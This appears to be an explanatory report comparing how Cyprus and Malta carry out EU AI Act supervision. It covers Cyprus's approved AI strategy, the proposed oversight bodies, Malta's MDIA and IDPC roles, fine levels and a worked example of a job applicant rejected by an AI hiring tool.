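On 14 October Damianou was still presenting 16 flagship programmes, according to CNA's *Στρατηγική για ΤΝ με 16 εμβληματικά προγράμματα έως το 2032* (2026) ("Strategy for AI with 16 flagship programmes to 2032"). Four weeks later the Council of Ministers approved 12 programmes.

| | Draft, July 2026 | Approved strategy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
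| Priority sectors | Eight | Five, plus the public sector as the main priority |
| Flagship programmes | 16 | 12 |
| Research fields | Six | Five |
| AI adoption by 2032 | 75% in one place, 50% in another | 75% of businesses |
| AI specialists | About 3,000 | At least 3,000 |
| Economic scenario | Up to 15% higher productivity, 12% higher GDP | Up to 15% and up to 12%, if investments and reforms go ahead |
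| Funding | No overall budget | Major costs left to a later action plan |

The critique had argued that eight sectors were too many for a small state and suggested starting with three. The eight were government, finance, health, tourism, legal services, education, shipping and entrepreneurship. The cut to five appears to be a response, but two of the three removed sectors are still covered elsewhere. Government is now a priority in its own right and education has its own programme, while entrepreneurship has no obvious new place. The reduction in flagship programmes could matter more if officials dropped four projects rather than merging them with others.

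The final text also has stronger safeguards and clearer responsibilities but extends a key deadline, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus approves its AI strategy. Now it must fund it* (2026). It is unconfirmed which deadline was extended, but the draft had few firm dates, mainly those for the government cloud and the 2028 date for the computing roadmap and funding plan.

### The proposed National AI Authority

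The most contested proposed new body was a National AI Authority, which would oversee both the strategy and compliance with AI rules. The critique in Cyprus Mail argued that this created a conflict of interest, because the authority might promote AI, run shared systems and then judge whether those systems were safe and lawful. It called for independent checks by bodies such as the data protection commissioner, the ombudsman and the auditor general, and for a public register of the government's AI systems.

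The objection is strong. An organisation that has spent two years persuading ministries to adopt a tool will find it awkward to announce that the tool discriminates. Cyprus also has a main regulator for the AI Act already, the Commissioner of Communications, so a second body with a compliance role would need clear limits.

Other responsibilities in the draft overlapped too. Both the authority and the Taskforce would monitor progress. The Deputy Ministry would be responsible for carrying out the strategy, but the Chief Scientist would be its "accountable custodian". The draft also proposed a council of ministries, specialist committees and an innovation hub. The Computer Society asked who would control the budget, who would step in when a project failed and who would answer for missed targets. It was also formally seeking seats on the new bodies, so it had an interest in how the government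 designed them.

It is unconfirmed whether the approved strategy still includes the National AI Authority. In mid-October Damianou still planned new structures for using AI in government and the economy, but the authority may not have been among them. The clearer responsibilities in the final text may have resolved some of the overlap, but a conflict of interest would remain if one body still both promotes AI and checks it.

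### Who will pay?

Critics agreed most about funding. The Computer Society wanted a single plan with the cost, funding source and timetable of each main programme. The critique in Cyprus Mail called for the same plan and for yearly milestones, because the draft mostly used overlapping periods such as "6–12 months" and "2026–2032". Andreou and Tziouvas, who were more favourable, also asked for funding over several years and a clear division of responsibilities.

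The government has left funding decisions to the action plan. Some delay is reasonable, because officials can't estimate a project's cost before they have designed it. But Damianou presented his department's 2027 budget the day before the Council of Ministers approved the strategy. Unless the government finds money for the action plan within that budget or adds to it during the year, new programmes that need their own funding may have to wait until 2028.

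## Who supervises AI systems in each country, and with what powers?

In Malta, the MDIA supervises most AI systems, while the Information and Data Protection Commissioner (IDPC) covers policing, border control, the courts and a few other sensitive areas. Both have been able to use their AI Act powers since 2 August 2026. Cyprus gave the equivalent jobs to its Commissioner of Communications and its Commissioner for Personal Data Protection in January 2025. But the bill that would let officials inspect premises and impose fines was still out for consultation in September 2026, and there is no sign that parliament has passed it since.

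### Malta's voluntary certificates

Malta had a scheme for certifying software several years before the AI Act. Parliament set up the MDIA in 2018, when the government wanted to attract blockchain companies, and certification was its main job. A companion law, the Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act, defined what the MDIA could certify. These "innovative technology arrangements" were at first blockchains and smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements automatically). The MDIA extended the scheme to AI in October 2019, the month the first national AI strategy came out.

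Certification had four main steps:

1. The company behind the system applied to the MDIA and described what the system was for and how it worked. A foreign company needed a representative in Malta.
2. The company appointed a technical administrator, who had to be able to step in if something went seriously wrong.
3. An independent auditor, registered with the MDIA, compared the system with the company's description. The auditor also checked its security, reliability and handling of personal data.
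4. The MDIA reviewed the audit and, if satisfied, certified the system for the purposes the company had named.

A certificate therefore confirmed only that the software had the features its owner described. It did not cover whether the business behind the software was sound, and a certified trading program could still lose its users' money.

The Maltese government also wanted certificates showing that AI developers had behaved ethically. Its 2019 ethical AI framework has four principles: AI should respect human autonomy, avoid harm, treat people fairly and be explainable. The framework was guidance and carried no fines, so companies could use certification to show that they took it seriously.

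It is unclear how many companies have had AI systems certified by the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA). Its *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 gives no figure, though it lists the number of digital skills bootcamps (23), scholarships (23) and summer students (17). It would probably have included a large number of certificates too. According to the same report, a newer scheme, the Technology Assessment Recognition Framework, has replaced the original certification of blockchains and smart contracts. The MDIA still approves individual technical experts, including AI specialists. In 2025 it approved two new experts, renewed six and rejected one. It is unconfirmed whether any company still asks the MDIA to certify an AI system.

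The AI Act requires an assessment only for high-risk systems, and a Maltese certificate doesn't replace that assessment. Malta's old certification scheme was stricter in one respect, because it always involved an outside auditor. Under the AI Act, the maker of a hiring tool will normally assess its own product, and the regulator may or may not check it afterwards.

### How Malta divides the work

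On 10 October 2025 the government published two legal notices that apply the AI Act in Malta. Legal Notice 226, the Government of Malta's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations, 2025* (2025), makes the MDIA the default market surveillance authority, so it supervises every AI system that no other law assigns to another authority. The MDIA is also the single point of contact, the only operator of the national regulatory sandbox and the notifying authority, though it leaves the technical assessment of certifying organisations to the National Accreditation Board.

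Brincat, the MDIA's chief executive, says Malta was the first EU country to publish a national law fully implementing the Act. In April 2026, the European Commission's contact list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, still had a dash beside Malta, though it already named Cyprus's Commissioner of Communications.

Legal Notice 227, the Government of Malta's *Artificial Intelligence (Designation of the Information and Data Protection Commissioner)* (2025), gives the IDPC a fixed list of high-risk systems:

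- biometric systems, such as facial recognition, for law enforcement, border management, justice and democracy;
- software that ranks emergency calls or decides which emergency patients need treatment first;
- police tools, including lie detectors and systems that assess evidence or the risk of reoffending;
- systems for migration, asylum and border control;
- systems that help judges interpret the law, or that aim to influence how people vote.

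The MDIA's annual report describes this as AI for law enforcement, but the list is clearly wider. A hospital's triage software is on it.

The IDPC also enforces four of the AI Act's bans. They cover predicting crime from a person's profile alone, building face databases by scraping the internet or CCTV, using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The MDIA enforces the other bans by default, including the ban on emotion recognition at work and the new one on sexual deepfakes.

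The police need a magistrate's permission to use live facial recognition where it remains legal, such as in a search for a kidnapped child. In an emergency they can start without permission but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the magistrate refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. The police must also notify the IDPC of each use.

The IDPC also carries out the outside assessment when a biometric system for the police, immigration or asylum authorities needs one. This can conflict with its other duties, because it may have to find fault with a system it approved itself.

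The Malta Financial Services Authority, which regulates banks and insurers, has only a supporting role. The MDIA supervises their high-risk AI and passes on anything that might be relevant to their financial stability, and the Authority must give the MDIA any information it requests. The minister responsible for the MDIA, currently Schembri, can add other market surveillance authorities by order.

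### What the Maltese authorities can do now

MDIA's guide to the Act, *Artificial Intelligence*, dates the national enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. So far, national authorities can enforce the bans, the transparency duties (such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot) and the duty to promote AI literacy. Most of the high-risk rules, and so most of the IDPC's list, will not take effect until December 2027.

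According to the Commission, market surveillance authorities can order corrections, impose fines, monitor systems remotely, and demand documents, data sets and source code.

Malta's fines are easy to misread. Ganado Advocates' *Malta’s AI Act Framework*, a law firm's summary, gives the maximum as €350,000 or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to €12,000 for each day that a breach continues. These figures are in Legal Notice 226, but the summary omits an important clause, under which they apply "without prejudice" to the AI Act's own penalties. The Act's ceilings, which Pinsent Masons lists in an article on Luxembourg's draft law, are far higher:

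- €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned uses of AI;
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect information.

A large company should plan for those ceilings. For a small one, the Maltese maximum may be higher, because the AI Act limits fines on small and medium-sized businesses to the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. Once the high-risk rules apply, a firm with a turnover of €3 million that breaks them would face a fine of at most €90,000 under the Act but €350,000 under the Maltese notice. It isn't clear how the two sets of fines fit together, so a company fined above the Act's limit would have an obvious reason to appeal.

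Public bodies face much lower fines, of at most €50,000 per breach plus €50 for each day they ignore the regulator, or €18,250 over a year. The low limit matters most for the IDPC, because the police, border authorities and courts are the main users of the systems on its list. They would worry more about an order to stop using a system than about the fine.

Both authorities must also start proceedings within two years of the alleged breach, regardless of when they discover it. Two years is short for AI cases, because people may take years to learn that a system treated them unfairly.

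### The MDIA's staff and its other jobs

The MDIA had 44 employees in 2025, 12 more than the year before. They also handle cybersecurity certification, data-sharing rules, digital skills, the innovation hub and Malta's version of the EU digital identity wallet. The annual report doesn't show how many of them work on AI Act supervision. The €2.5 million the MDIA devoted to AI that year doesn't show the scale of that supervision either, because it includes grants and events.

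So far its work on the Act has mostly been advice. In 2025 it opened an AI helpdesk, published compliance tools and held more than 15 information sessions. The report mentions no investigations under the Act, but the enforcement powers came later. There is no public record of an AI Act fine in Malta since August 2026.

The MDIA also has a conflict of interest, because it writes the national AI strategy, funds AI projects and supports dozens of start-ups that it may have to fine. Critics in Cyprus made the same objection to the country's proposed National AI Authority. The MDIA's organisation chart puts supervision and the innovation hub in separate units, which reduces the conflict a little, but both units report to the same chief executive.

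The sandbox brings the two roles closest together. The MDIA already runs a Technology Sandbox for new technologies in general, which had ten active applications in 2025. Two participants continued from earlier years and three finished. Of the five new candidates, two got in, two were still waiting at year-end and one withdrew. It is unconfirmed whether this sandbox will also serve as the one the AI Act requires by August 2027. In an AI Act sandbox, companies that act in good faith are safe from administrative fines but remain liable for any damage they cause. Small businesses get priority.

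### Cyprus named its authorities early

By mid-November 2024, Cyprus had told the European Commission that its Commissioner for Personal Data Protection, ombudsman and Attorney-General would protect fundamental rights where high-risk AI is involved, according to Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). These bodies can ask for the documents that the AI Act requires for a high-risk system and, if those aren't sufficient, request a technical test.

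Cyprus's Council of Ministers chose the regulators on 22 January 2025, the day it set up the National AI Taskforce. According to Damianou's statement in Invest Cyprus' *Deputy Minister welcomes Cabinet formation of National AI Taskforce*, the Council gave the Commissioner of Communications all three AI Act roles and made the Commissioner for Personal Data Protection a second market surveillance authority within her own field. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the EU's 2 August 2025 deadline for these appointments.

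The law accompanying those appointments has taken much longer. In November 2025 an official told parliament that the government would present the bill in March 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Regulations and implications of AI use on society discussed in House* (2025). It was still not public in early August. Maria Christofidou, the Commissioner for Personal Data Protection, said then that a study on how to organise the work was unfinished, as Sigmalive's *EU tightens rules on AI* reported. Nobody had yet decided on staffing, training, the complaints process or how the authorities would use their powers. The consultation on the bill opened within days and closed on 16 September.

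### What the Cypriot bill would change

The bill would let officials enter business premises, though not private homes, gather information and summon witnesses. Anyone who obstructed them could face six months in prison, a fine of up to €10,000, or both. The authorities could also issue warnings and withdraw or recall an AI system. These details come from Cyprus Mail's *Violators of proposed AI laws could face fines of €35 million* (2026).

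Cyprus's proposed fines follow the AI Act more closely than Malta's do. Companies would face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned uses, and up to €15 million or 3% for other breaches by providers, importers and distributors. Fines for minor offences would reach up to €30,000, or €60,000 for repeat offences. Anyone could file a complaint, and anyone harmed by an authority's decision could go to the administrative court.

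Cyprus's Central Bank would supervise high-risk AI in financial institutions, a larger role than Malta gives its financial regulator. The published accounts are less clear about how the two commissioners would divide their responsibilities. The division will probably resemble Malta's, because the AI Act requires a data protection authority or a similar body to supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts.

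A second bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Directorate inside the Office of the Commissioner of Communications. The Office already has an AI team, whose size is not public. Commissioner Marios Pieris introduced the team to Skourides in July 2026. They also discussed writing a practical guide to the Act, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus seeks closer ties on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity* (2026).

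The first bill also provides for a regulatory sandbox. Cyprus can draw on Malta's experience here, since the MDIA and Cyprus's Digital Security Authority signed an agreement in 2025 to share information on sandboxes, AI literacy and cybersecurity.

### Can Cyprus enforce the AI Act without the bill?

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so companies in Cyprus must obey it whether or not parliament passes a law, but it is unclear what happens to those that don't.

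The Commissioner's Office says there is no institutional vacuum in Cyprus because the 2025 cabinet decision already assigned responsibilities. But Politis' *Cyprus Moves to Implement EU AI Rulebook* reports that a representative of the same office said the country still needs national legislation to define the authorities' powers over inspections, supervision and sanctions.

Romania's telecoms regulator, ANCOM, says that Romanian authorities can check compliance and punish breaches only once the national law is in force. Cypriot law may give authorities slightly more scope to act without such a law, but a company fined under the AI Act in Cyprus today would have a good case in court. No such fine is publicly known.

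In November, Parliament was also considering a broader draft declaration of 33 digital rights, including a right to challenge decisions made by AI (Georgiou, 2026, *Cyprus Parliament Moves to Define Digital Rights in the AI Era*). That right may be useful, but inspectors would still need the AI bill.

### An example: an AI tool rejects a job applicant

Suppose an AI tool rejects a woman's application for a hotel job within a minute. She suspects it marks down anyone with a career gap, which would affect many mothers.

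In Malta, a job applicant would complain to the MDIA through its online form, because hiring is not on the IDPC's list. The MDIA must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but that doesn't entitle the applicant to compensation or a new interview. The MDIA has little to enforce yet, because the makers of hiring tools don't have to meet the strict duties until December 2027. After that, it could ask for the tool's data and documents, test whether the tool penalises career gaps and order the maker to fix it.

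The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, would help her sooner. She can ask the hotel what information it holds about her and challenge a significant decision that a computer made alone. If the hotel refuses, she can complain to the IDPC, which handles such cases separately from its AI Act work.

In Cyprus, a person with a complaint about an AI system would take it to the Commissioner of Communications. The AI Act gives them the right to complain, but the procedure was still undecided in August. The Commissioner for Personal Data Protection could already handle a complaint under the GDPR. They could also go to the ombudsman, whose office is Cyprus's equality body and can investigate discrimination by private employers.

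A few changes to the facts would alter the answer:

| Change | Malta | Cyprus |
|---|---|---|
| The tool judges applicants' emotions on video | The AI Act bans this, and the MDIA can act now | The same ban applies, but the power to fine is doubtful without the bill |
| A chatbot interviews her without revealing that it is AI | The MDIA can enforce the transparency rules now | The same rules apply, with the same doubt |
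| The employer is a ministry | The MDIA can fine it no more than €50,000, plus €50 a day | The ombudsman can also investigate it as a public body |
| The employer is a bank | The MDIA remains in charge and can ask the financial regulator for information | The Commissioner of Communications probably remains in charge, because the AI Act gives financial regulators only AI directly connected with financial services |

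The employer might also have used a general chatbot to rank the applications. If the chatbot's maker also built the underlying model, the European Commission's AI Office generally supervises the chatbot instead of a national authority. A rejected applicant could then use the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which accepts complaints only about systems under the AI Office's exclusive control. She is unlikely to know who built the model, so she may have to ask the employer to find out which regulator to contact.
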